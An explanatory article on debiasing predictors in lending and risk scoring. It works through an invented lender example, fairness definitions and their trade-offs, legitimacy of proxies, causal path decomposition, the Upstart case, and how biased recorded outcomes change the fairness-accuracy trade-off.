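# Removing bias from predictors when it costs accuracy: how far to go

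## What a predictor is, and what it means to remove bias from one

A predictor is a rule or model that uses facts about a person to forecast an outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan, commit another crime or develop a disease. Banks, courts and hospitals build predictors from records of past cases and apply them to new ones. The resulting decisions often differ between social groups. For example, a credit model may approve white applicants far more often than Black applicants, even though its data doesn't include race. Developers can reduce or remove that difference, which researchers call debiasing. But part of the difference may come from information that helps predict repayment, and a model without that information makes more mistakes, so developers have to decide how much of the difference to remove.

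### A lender with one fact to go on

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and enough money for 1,300 loans. It knows only whether each applicant has a clean payment record or has missed payments. In group A, 800 people have clean records, and in group B, 500 do. In both groups, 90% of the people with clean records would repay the loan, as would 40% of those with missed payments.

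A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, here repayment. In Group A, 720 people with clean records and 80 without repay, so the base rate is 80%. In Group B, 450 people with clean records and 200 without repay, so the base rate is 65%.

The obvious policy is to lend to everybody with a clean record and nobody else, which uses up the 1,300 loans. Group A's approval rate is then 80% and group B's is 50%. The approval ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, is 0.625, where 1.0 would be exact parity. Of the 1,300 borrowers, 130 default. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that match the outcome, is 79.5%, because the lender is right about the 1,170 borrowers who repay and about 420 of the 700 people it refuses, who would have defaulted. No other rule is more accurate on these facts, because accuracy is highest when the lender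 approves the people whose chance of repaying is above one half and refuses the rest (see the textbook chapter *Classification*).

Suppose the lender must approve both groups at the same rate and still makes 1,300 loans, 650 to each group. In group A, the lender has to refuse 150 people with clean records. In group B, it approves all 500 people with clean records and another 150 with missed payments. Defaults rise from 130 to 205, and accuracy falls to 72.0%.

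The lender ignored payment records when it turned away the 150 good risks in group A and accepted the 150 poor ones in group B. Each swap replaces a borrower who has a 90% chance of repaying with one who has a 40% chance, so on average each adds half a default and all 150 add 75. The lender still prefers clean records within each group but no longer does so across groups, since applicants with clean records always get a loan in group B but only about four times in five in group A.

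The lender can do this only by using group membership in its decisions. If it isn't allowed to, it must ignore the payment record to equalise approval rates, because any preference for clean records favours group A. It would then have to pick its 1,300 borrowers at random, with about 358 defaults and an accuracy of 56.8%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of what the lender wants, though. With unlimited money, it could approve all 2,000 applicants and be right 72.5% of the time, slightly more often than under the equal-approval rule, but 550 borrowers would default. A default usually costs far more than a repaid loan earns, and *Classification* assumes, for illustration, that it costs six times as much. At that ratio, the clean-record policy makes a net gain equal to the return on 390 repaid loans, while the equal-approval policy makes a net loss equal to the return on 135. Researchers use the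 term data utility for how useful the data or the predictor remains for its legitimate purpose, whether they measure it by accuracy or by the results of the decisions.

### Protected attributes, proxies and recorded outcomes

Groups A and B differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which unequal treatment is suspect or unlawful. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

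The simplest remedy is to delete the protected attribute from the data. In the example this changes nothing, because the clean-record policy never used the attribute. The payment record is itself a proxy, a permitted feature that also carries information about the protected attribute. Of the applicants with clean records, 62% belong to group A, compared with 29% of the others. Many weak proxies together can predict the attribute well. As *Classification* points out, one visit to a website reveals little about a visitor's sex, but a whole browsing history can reveal it fairly reliably. A model with many such features can reconstruct the deleted attribute because doing so improves its forecasts.

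The effect appears in real lending. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, examined 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A simple statistical model without sensitive attributes still had an approval ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup. A neural network predicted defaults more accurately but lowered the ratio to 0.58.

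Proxies differ in how closely they concern the applicant. Unlike a payment record, the default rate at an applicant's college describes other people's loans. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a case against the company Earnest Operations. According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included, until September 2017, a subscore for the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan default associated with the applicant's college. A higher total score brought a better interest rate. The office alleged that the subscore penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations, paid the settlement and agreed to stop using the variable.

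The office rested its case partly on the federal Act, but the federal position has since changed. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Act, removed the regulation's "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognize liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without unequal treatment (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The regulation still covers neutral criteria that a lender intentionally uses as proxies to discriminate, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A group difference in a lender's model may therefore be unlawful in one place or year and lawful in another.

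The label is the outcome recorded in the data. Developers train the predictor on it and measure accuracy against it, but it can differ from the event they care about. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) studied American credit scores from 2003, using data that counted people as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months. Someone who neglected a store card but never missed a mortgage payment would count as a defaulter. At the score lenders commonly required for their best rates, 18% of people defaulted in this sense, while the chance of default on any one new loan was only about 2%. In the invented example, the record matches the truth. Real records may also contain more errors against one group, in which case accuracy partly measures agreement with those errors.

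### Three definitions of an unbiased predictor

Removing bias presupposes a definition of its absence. Researchers have proposed dozens, and three of them matter most.

Statistical parity holds when approval rates are equal across groups. The equal-approval policy meets it, but the clean-record policy fails because it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) observe in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that parity needs no recorded outcomes, so an auditor can check it where nobody knows who would have repaid or where nobody trusts the records. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. They also object that parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. Here, a lender who knew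 for certain who would repay would approve 80% of group A and 65% of group B, a ratio of 0.81.

Error-rate balance, which Hardt and colleagues introduced as equalized odds, holds when every group has the same rate of false refusals and the same rate of false approvals. A false refusal is the rejection of a person who would have repaid. The clean-record policy rejects 80 of the 800 such people in group A, or 10%, and 200 of the 650 in group B, or 31%. Creditworthy people in group B are thus about three times as likely to be refused, although the lender treats identical payment records identically. False approvals, which are loans to people who go on to default, are more common in group A, where 40% of defaulters get a loan, compared with 14% in group B. A perfect predictor always satisfies error-rate balance because it makes neither error.

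To balance its error rates with the least loss of accuracy, the lender would approve about 678 of the 800 clean records in group A, and in group B all 500 clean records plus about 114 people with missed payments. Critics object that the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so balancing them makes the predictor worse for somebody. The reply in *Classification* is that comparing error rates shows who bears the burden of the mistakes. Hardt and colleagues add that balancing error rates creates an incentive to improve predictions, because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender, which, unlike the applicants, can pay for better data. They also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which in lending would balance only the rate of false refusals.

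Scores are calibrated when the same score means the same chance of the outcome in every group. If the lender scores applicants with clean records 0.9 and the others 0.4, its scores are exactly calibrated, because those are the repayment rates in both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a decision-maker who sets one approval cutoff for everyone needs calibration. Without it, the same score would mean a higher chance of repayment in one group than in the other. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores with no special effort, at least when the data reveal group membership, so requiring calibration changes little. The clean-record policy uses perfectly calibrated scores and still turns away 31% of group B's creditworthy applicants.

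| | Clean records only | Equal approval rates | Balanced error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,292 |
| Approval rate, A and B | 80% and 50% | 65% and 65% | 68% and 61% |
| Approval ratio | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| False refusals, A and B | 10% and 31% | 27% and 22% | 24% and 24% |
| False approvals, A and B | 40% and 14% | 33% and 40% | 34% and 34% |
| Borrowers who repay, A and B | 90% and 90% | 90% and 78% | 90% and 81% |
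| Defaults | 130 | 205 | 186 |
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 72.0% | 73.5% |

Equal approval rates reverse the gap in false refusals, so creditworthy people in group A are refused more often than those in group B. Under balanced error rates, the lender approves 76% of the repayers and 34% of the defaulters in each group, but group A's approval rate stays about six points higher because it has more repayers.

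The three criteria usually can't all hold at once when groups have different base rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general form of the conflict between calibration and balanced errors, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) measures how far a predictor must fall short of them. This conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of re-offending. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders found that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two sides were applying different criteria, and that the tool met one and failed the other.

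### The decisions that follow

Anyone debiasing a real predictor must first decide what to remove. The payment record and the college default rate both reveal group membership, and both may predict repayment, but a lender could reasonably keep one and drop the other. The lender must also decide which record of outcomes to trust, because a figure like 79.5% is only as reliable as the outcomes used to calculate it.

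Developers also choose when to intervene. They can change the data before training, build the criterion into training, or leave the predictor unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards, as the lender did with its 150 swaps.

Estimates of how much a lender loses by removing bias vary widely. Hardt and colleagues calculated, for the 2003 credit scores, that one cutoff for all races would keep 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, balanced error rates 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. Alcarva raised the approval ratio to 0.85 with a loss of 1.1 points of AUC (the chance, in percent, that a predictor ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter), and concluded that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. These findings can both be right, because a lender can lose a lot of profit while losing little ranking ability, and because Hardt and colleagues calculated the loss from exact parity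 while Alcarva stopped short of it.

Full removal means debiasing until the chosen group difference is zero, and partial removal means stopping before that. If the invented lender makes 75 swaps instead of 150, approval rates become 72.5% and 57.5%, a ratio of 0.79, with about 168 defaults and an accuracy of 75.8%. Debiasing strength, written λ, runs from 0 for the untouched predictor to 1 for full removal, so here λ is 0.5. Whether that is the right place to stop depends on the lender's tolerance, meaning the largest group difference or loss of accuracy it will accept. These calculations do not determine that tolerance.

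## Deciding which information is legitimate

The 30-point gap between the hypothetical lender's approval rates comes entirely from the payment record. The lender has to decide whether the gap is objectionable before choosing how much of it to remove. It may keep the gap if missed payments are a fair reason to refuse someone, but otherwise it should remove the gap and accept some loss.

A fact about an applicant can predict repayment, reveal the applicant's group, or do both. Facts that predict repayment and are equally common in both groups create no gap. Dropping facts that reveal the group but are unrelated to repayment does not reduce accuracy. Missed payments both predict repayment and reveal the group, so the gap remains even if the lender deletes group membership from its data.

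Some facts predict the outcome only because they indicate group membership. Suppose applicants live in two postcodes, East and West. East has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and West has the reverse. Where people live doesn't affect repayment, so 80% of group A and 65% of group B repay in both postcodes. Overall, 77% of people in East repay and only 68% in West, but the postcode helps the lender predict repayment only as a substitute for group membership. An applicant's payment record, by contrast, also separates good risks from bad ones within each group.

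American lawyers call a variable like this postcode a close proxy. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the online lending platform Upstart, describes a close proxy in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) as a variable that is predictive solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. It gives local geography as a common example, because residential segregation is so stark, and language preference as another. A lender that uses a close proxy may break the law whatever its business reasons. But courts and agencies have not defined the term clearly, and most real variables fall somewhere between the invented postcode and the payment record.

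### Three tests of legitimacy

A lender can defend using a fact about an applicant on the grounds that it is causally relevant to the outcome, that it serves a real need of the lender, or that the applicant is responsible for it.

Missed payments do rather badly on the test of causal relevance, because missing a card payment in March doesn't make anyone default in October. Both usually follow from something else, such as an unsteady income. The college an applicant attended is more relevant, because a degree can raise earnings and so help a borrower repay, although colleges also differ in how rich their students' families are. A postcode has little causal relevance, mostly through the local job market. The lender could relax the test and admit symptoms as well as causes, but then a postcode would pass wherever it indicated low income. Repayment data can't show which predictors are causes,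 because a symptom can predict default as well as a cause does. The test also ignores how the groups came to differ. If employers underpay group B, the low pay still causes defaults, so a lender that relies on this test alone will keep pay as a predictor.

The test of real need has a legal form, the disparate impact doctrine. As Relman Colfax sets it out, a court first asks whether a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, then whether it serves a legitimate business interest, such as identifying people who will repay. If it does, the court looks for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same interest with a smaller group difference. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, though the CFPB has dropped it from its credit regulation. The payment record easily passes the business interest test, as do the college, if it helps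 predict repayment, and a postcode that isn't a close proxy. Because almost anything that improves a forecast serves a lender's need, the doctrine has to rely mostly on the search for alternatives to rule information out. But the lender also gets to describe the need, and can describe it so that few alternatives meet it. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible.

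Missed payments meet the standard of answerability best, since the borrower agreed to pay, but a payment record doesn't distinguish someone who was careless from someone who lost a job. People in poorer neighbourhoods also more often acquire their first credit record from something other than a loan, such as a debt in collection, according to CFPB research cited by Relman Colfax. Applicants choose a college from those that admit them and that they can afford, but they don't choose how its other students fare. Democratic senators made this objection in the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations* (2020), arguing that a lender who scores colleges judges applicants by other people's characteristics. Postcodes meet the standard worst, because few people choose where they grow up. The weakness of answerability is that someone who lost a job through no fault of their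 own is still more likely to default, and a lender that ignores this may give them a debt they can't repay.

A lender would keep very little information if it required all three tests to be passed, and nearly everything if passing any one were enough. Overall, the case for using payment records is the strongest and the case for using postcodes is the weakest. The case for using a borrower's college falls in between, and regulators have repeatedly objected to lenders doing so. In 2014, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, found that Sallie Mae Bank had violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by using college default rates to price student loans.

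### Equal rates among people who are alike

Once the lender has a list of legitimate factors, it can require that people who are alike in those factors have the same chance of approval whatever their group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) analyses this requirement, called conditional statistical parity. If the lender counts the payment record as legitimate, its clean-record policy already meets the requirement, and the 30-point gap remains.

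The requirement matters when the lender also uses information outside the list. Suppose 1,300 applicants have clean records, but the lender has money for only 1,000 loans. It favours applicants from East because people there repay more often on average. How far it may favour them depends on which information it has declared legitimate.

| Factors declared legitimate | Loans to A and B | Share of clean records approved, A and B | Approval ratio |
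|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 and 500 | 63% and 100% | 1.0 |
| Payment record | 615 and 385 | 77% and 77% | 0.625 |
| Payment record and postcode | 714 and 286 | 89% and 57% | 0.40 |

If the list of legitimate factors is empty, the requirement is ordinary statistical parity. If the list contains the payment record, the lender has to stop favouring East. If it also contains the postcode, the lender may approve every applicant with a clean record in East and fewer than half of those in West, because the requirement now applies only among people in the same postcode. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who declares every factor legitimate faces no constraint, because the comparison is then between people with identical data, whom any predictor treats alike.

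All three policies lend only to people with clean records, so each leads to about 100 defaults. Exact parity therefore costs the lender nothing in this case, but it violates conditional parity, because the lender would have to approve everyone with a clean record in group B and only 63% of those in group A. Relman Colfax similarly warns that an auditor of an automated predictor who compares only applicants with similar risk scores assumes that the score is justified, and so may never look for another score that works as well with a smaller gap.

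Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of the list using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They simulated a court that detains 30% of defendants before trial. Detaining the riskiest 30%, with one cutoff for everybody, would mean detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Equal detention rates for the two groups would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%. The researchers then put one factor on the list, the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands (none, one or two, three or four, and five or more). Equal rates within each band would raise violent crime by an estimated 4%, less than half as much, although the court would still need separate cutoffs for each race within each band.

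### Splitting a group difference by its causes

Conditional parity treats each factor as wholly legitimate or wholly illegitimate, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing any one of them. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2025), split a group difference according to the causal paths that produce it and measure the accuracy lost by removing each path. On the direct path, group membership itself affects the outcome, as when an employer pays women less for the same work. The indirect path runs through a mediator, something that group membership influences, such as education. The spurious path runs through a confounder, something correlated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age if the women in the data happen to be older.

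The invented lender's data contain no direct path from group to repayment, because people with the same payment record repay at the same rate in both groups. Clean records are 30 percentage points more common in group A, and a clean record raises the chance of repayment by 50 points, so the difference in records accounts for the entire 15-point difference in base rates.

For any chosen set of paths, Plečko and Bareinboim train the most accurate predictor they can that transmits no effect along those paths and keeps the effect along the remaining paths as large as it is in the recorded outcomes. The second condition stops proxies from absorbing the missing effect. They then measure how much the group difference shrinks and how much the predictor's error grows when each path is removed. Because these changes depend on which paths have already been removed, they average them over all six possible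 orders. The causal fairness/utility ratio is the average reduction in the group difference divided by the average increase in error. A higher ratio means that removing the path adds less error for the same reduction in the group difference.

Their simplest example shows why indirect paths tend to be expensive. Let X be group membership (0 or 1), W a mediator and Y the outcome:

W = βX + noise

Y = αX + γW + noise

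The two groups differ by α + βγ on average. Dropping αX from the predictor removes the direct path and reduces the difference by α. Dropping γW removes the indirect path and reduces it by a further βγ. But W also varies within each group for reasons unrelated to X, and the predictor loses that information too. The invented lender loses information in the same way when it has to ignore the payment record to equalise approval rates.

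Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to American census data on salaries. The full version of the paper, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), adds the Broward County data and data on credit-card defaults.

| | Salaries, by sex | Re-offending, by race | Credit default, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | gap falls 0.20, error rises 0.01 or less | negligible cost in AUC | no significant effect |
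| Indirect path | gap falls 0.15, error rises 0.06 to 0.07 | gap falls 5%, AUC falls about 12% | gap falls 1.5%, AUC falls 5% |
| Spurious path | gap grows 0.06, error rises 0.02 to 0.03 | gap falls 3%, AUC falls 6% | no significant effect |

Removing the indirect path reduced accuracy the most in all three datasets. For salaries, measured on a logarithmic scale, removing the direct path eliminated the largest part of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, so the imaginary design team removed that path and kept the others. In the Broward County data, the ratio of gap removed to accuracy lost slightly favoured removing the spurious path, which runs through age and sex. The imaginary team for that dataset removed the direct and spurious paths and kept the indirect one, which runs through juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

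The credit team could have reduced the gap by 1.5%, but it removed nothing. After consulting a regulatory expert, it decided that the mediators were justifiable because they reflected customers' spending behaviour. The mediators included education, employment and marital status as well as financial history. Marital status doesn't really describe spending behaviour, and it is a protected attribute in American lending. The method can give each mediator its own path, so the team could have removed marital status and kept the rest. The team's decision depended on whether the mediators were legitimate, which the ratio can't determine because it measures only the trade-off involved in a removal.

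The method also depends on knowing the causal diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that every variable is classified correctly and that no hidden factor influences both the group and the outcome, though they note that researchers can sometimes calculate bounds without the full assumptions. The classification can be disputed. They list zip code as an example of a confounder, a variable the protected attribute doesn't influence. But Relman Colfax traces the predictive value of local geography to segregation, and if race affects where people can live, zip code is a mediator. A gap due to zip code would then count as indirect instead of spurious, and a team that had approved only indirect effects would keep it.

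### How Upstart rescaled colleges

Upstart has used information about loan applicants' education since its platform launched in 2014. At one time its predictor placed each college in one of eight groups, mainly according to the average admission-test scores of incoming students. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), writing for the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, called those scores "a deeply flawed and biased metric". The Center also requested quotes for applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences came from changes to its model and to the test applicant's credit report between quotes. By its own account, though, more than 95% of historically Black colleges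 were in the bottom half of its groups.

Upstart then replaced test scores with the average income of each college's graduates, which has a more plausible causal connection with repayment. It also rescaled the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, colleges where at least 80% of the students belong to the same racial group. Instead of the raw figure, Upstart used the percentage by which each college's graduate income was above or below the average for its type of college.

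Suppose graduates of minority-serving institutions earn $48,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $60,000. A minority-serving institution whose graduates earn $52,800 is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart treats it as 10% above average overall, the same as a college outside the group whose graduates earn $66,000. A college outside the group whose graduates earn $52,800 is still treated as 12% below average.

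The adjustment keeps the differences within each kind of college. A minority-serving institution whose graduates do well still scores above one whose graduates do badly, and by the same proportion as before. The adjustment removes the average difference between the two kinds of college, which is $12,000 in the example. Part of that difference may reflect poorer families or discrimination by employers, and part may predict repayment, but the adjustment removes all of it. This probably loses little information, since a lender can also see the applicant's own income.

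The removal was full for that one comparison, because the two averages became equal, but partial for the predictor as a whole. A college where 79% of the students are Black gets no adjustment, and neither does a Black graduate of a mostly white college. Equal averages also don't guarantee equal shares in the top groups if incomes vary more among one kind of college than the other. The adjustment also comes close to a legal limit. Relman Colfax notes that treating people differently by race is discrimination even with good intentions. Upstart's rule depends on the college's racial make-up, not the applicant's race, so a white graduate of Howard benefits as much as a Black one.

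Relman Colfax tested the predictor after these changes. In its 2024 report, the firm found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, although its method could not rule out combinations of variables that were. It also found that Upstart's predictor still approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to narrow that gap.

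## Checking whether the recorded outcomes are biased

Lenders measure a predictor's accuracy against recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. Suppose the records list some of group B's repayers as defaulters. A predictor that copies those errors will score well, while a fairer one that approves those borrowers will score worse, even though its forecasts about them are correct. If this is what usually happens, the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from errors in the records, and debiasing a predictor doesn't reduce its true accuracy.

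Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that accuracy often means only agreement with the labels. Their example is redlining, the American practice of refusing loans to qualified Black applicants. If a developer trains a model on data that mark those applicants as likely defaulters, the model will reject Black applicants who would have repaid, and those rejections will count as correct when the model is tested against the same data.

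In the draft *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025), an Oxford law professor, goes furthest, concluding that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, only a choice about which outcome to measure. For example, an employer who wants good employees may train a model to find candidates who resemble its current staff, because a computer can measure resemblance. The model's accuracy is then how well it predicts resemblance, not how well it identifies good employees.

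In a well-known American case, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that scored patients' risk. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) reports that Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the algorithm used health costs to represent health needs, and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The bias could arise even if every recorded cost was accurate. Correcting the scores would probably have made them worse at predicting costs but better at predicting needs, so the measured effect on accuracy would depend on which outcome was used.

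Balancing error rates can lower accuracy even when the records are perfectly correct. It lowers the invented lender's accuracy from 79.5% to 73.5%, because the lender equalises the errors partly by making more of them in group A. This contradicts Cofone's further claim that criteria built from error rates can't conflict with accuracy because they are themselves about accuracy. The argument about biased records is stronger, but it depends on how biased the records are.

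### A world in which fairness costs nothing

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that one can always describe a world without the trade-off. They assume that the recorded outcomes are true and that the features describe one group less clearly than the other. In their example, the feature is an exam score, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people score 4 on average in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 if they are privileged and 1 if they are unprivileged. Scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.

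The most accurate cutoff for each group lies halfway between its two averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. Those cutoffs wrongly refuse 2.3% of qualified privileged people and 6.7% of qualified unprivileged people. Lowering the unprivileged group's cutoff to 2 equalises false refusals at 2.3%, but it raises that group's false approvals from 6.7% to 15.9% and its overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

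If unqualified people in the unprivileged group scored 0 on average instead of 1, a cutoff of 2 would be the most accurate for both groups, and equal treatment would not reduce accuracy. Dutta and colleagues call such replacement scores ideal distributions and prove that they exist whenever qualified and unqualified people are harder to tell apart in one group than in the other. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy against ideal data instead of the data they have.

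The proof doesn't establish that the ideal data are closer to the truth. The construction works the same way whether the scores came from prejudice, a badly written exam or a real difference between the groups. Dutta and colleagues also note that the ideal distributions aren't unique, so a developer would have to choose among them. The 15.9% of unqualified people who pass under the lower cutoff are still unqualified, so a lender that approved them would lose money on them, whatever their scores would have been in a better world.

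Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, use a stricter definition, under which the most accurate predictor must be exactly fair however the two kinds of error are weighted. They point out that Dutta and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the groups with an approximate measure of error. For a single bell-shaped score, the stricter definition requires both groups to have the same base rate, so groups that truly repay at rates of 80% and 65% can't meet it, however accurate the records are.

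Dutta and colleagues also propose collecting more information, a remedy that needs no imaginary data. Suppose the unprivileged group takes a second exam, on which the unqualified average 1 and the qualified average 2. If the lender keeps false refusals at 2.3%, false approvals fall from 15.9% to about 12.3%. The second exam helps because it provides information about qualification that the first doesn't.

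### When a fairness constraint finds the right rule

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) start with accurate records, corrupt them in a known way, and ask whether a learner that sees only the corrupted records can still find the best rule. In the accurate records, the best rule for each group approves the same share of people and makes mistakes at the same rate. They corrupt the records by relabeling some of group B's repayers as defaulters or by dropping some people from the data.

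In one example that fits their model, each group has 1,000 applicants, half with strong applications and half with weak ones. The repayment rate is 80% for strong applicants and 20% for weak ones. The most accurate rule approves only the strong applicants in both groups and is right 80% of the time. If the records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters, only 40% of its strong applicants appear to repay, so a learner that maximises accuracy on these records refuses everybody in group B.

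| | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in group A only | 77.5% | 65% |
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 72.5% | 80% |

According to the records, the fairer rule costs five points of accuracy. In truth it gains fifteen.

If a learner has to satisfy equal opportunity, meaning equal rates of false refusal, it can find the fairer rule without knowing that the records are wrong. The errors in the records affect strong and weak applicants alike, so the best rule still refuses 20% of recorded repayers in each group and meets the requirement. A learner that refused everybody in group B would have to refuse everybody in group A too, which would add 300 recorded errors in group A and remove only 100 in group B.

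Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rule as long as two inequalities hold. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that recovery fails whenever either is violated. If mislabelled repayers are the only problem, the inequalities reduce to

2sν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

where s is group B's share of the population, ν is the share of its repayers whom the records list as defaulters, and η is the best rule's error rate. In the example, s is 0.5 and η is 0.2, so the constraint works until ν reaches 75%. The learner doesn't need the constraint while ν is below 37.5%, because most strong applicants in group B still appear to repay. Between those two values the constraint makes the difference between a good rule and a bad one.

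Error-rate balance does not work as a fairness criterion when the recorded outcomes are biased. In the example, the best rule approves 40% of group B's recorded defaulters and only 20% of group A's, because many of group B's recorded defaulters are really repayers. Removing this apparent unfairness would mean abandoning the best rule.

Statistical parity fails in a different situation, when repayers are missing from one group's data. Suppose the best rule makes no errors and approves half of each group, but half of group B's repayers are missing. The rule then appears to approve only a third of group B, so it seems to violate parity. Sharma and Deshpande derive an exact condition for parity to work under label bias, where Blum and Stangl had thought it inadequate. When mislabelled repayers are the only problem, this condition reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity.

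Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, reach a matching result for a firm, such as a lender, that approves everybody above a cutoff score. If past decision-makers mislabelled qualified people in the disadvantaged group (group B), a firm that imposes parity or equal false refusals on the biased data also achieves it on the true outcomes, but this doesn't hold for equal false approvals. They also explain how a constraint can raise profits. Biased records make the lender set group B's cutoff too high, and the constraint ties that cutoff to group A's, which is based on accurate records. Without a constraint, errors in group B's records don't affect decisions about group A, so a lender with few group B applicants has little reason to correct them.

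All these results depend on assumptions about the true world that a lender can't check from its data. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates. They concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, and cite evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ sharply between groups that commit them about equally often. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to any distribution of data, but only if the most accurate rule already satisfies equal opportunity and remains the most accurate after small distortions. Under those conditions, fairness doesn't reduce true accuracy, and the constraint corrects for the bias in the records. They also show that if the same bias affects the data repeatedly, and each round also loses some of group B's true defaulters, the constraint eventually stops recovering the best rule.

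### Tests with two sets of outcomes

The theory is hard to test because real data rarely contain both a biased and a sound record of the same event. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark for comparing debiasing methods, uses one of the few datasets that come close. It contains the actual school results of 856 pupils and predictions of those results that other researchers had collected from people.

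Defrance and colleagues trained predictors on the guesses and debiased them at a range of strengths, averaging over five random splits of the data. When they scored the predictors against other guesses, the fairer ones were less accurate, which is the usual trade-off. When they scored the same predictors against the actual results, the fairer ones were more accurate. The methods that had looked best on the guesses also did worse on the results, probably because a method can keep agreeing with biased guesses by keeping some of the bias.

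This is good evidence that the reversal can happen outside a mathematical model, but little evidence of how often it does. The dataset is small, and the researchers expected the guesses to be much more biased than the results, which probably contain some bias too. A lender is in a similar position if it trains a predictor on its loan officers' past approvals, which are also human guesses. A lender that trains on actual repayments already has something like the pupils' results. Defrance and colleagues found the usual loss of accuracy on five large census tasks for which they had only one set of outcomes.

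Favier and colleagues ran a controlled study of two kinds of bias. Label bias changes the recorded outcomes, while selection bias changes who appears in the data. Their example of selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system for choosing whom to audit led the tax authority to falsely accuse thousands of parents of fraud. The system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people who did the same thing.

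The researchers generated artificial data in which the outcome was unrelated to group membership, then added increasing amounts of either label bias or selection bias. They trained an ordinary predictor and four debiased ones on the corrupted data and scored them all on the clean data. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the predictor against a second model that tries to predict each person's group from the predictor's output, did best under label bias. But it did poorly under selection bias and put one group at a disadvantage.

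Favier and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Label bias doesn't alter who is in the data, so a rule that approves equal shares of the two groups in the corrupted data would also do so in the true population. Selection bias does alter who is in the data, so equal shares there may be unequal in the population. Suppose that 80% of both groups have clean payment records, that repayment rates are 90% and 40% as before, and that half of group B's repayers are missing from the data. Only 73% of the remaining people in group B have clean records. A lender that approves everyone with a clean record approves 80% of each group in the population, but in the data it appears to favour group A by seven points. If the lender adjusted its approvals to remove that gap, it would favour group B in the population.

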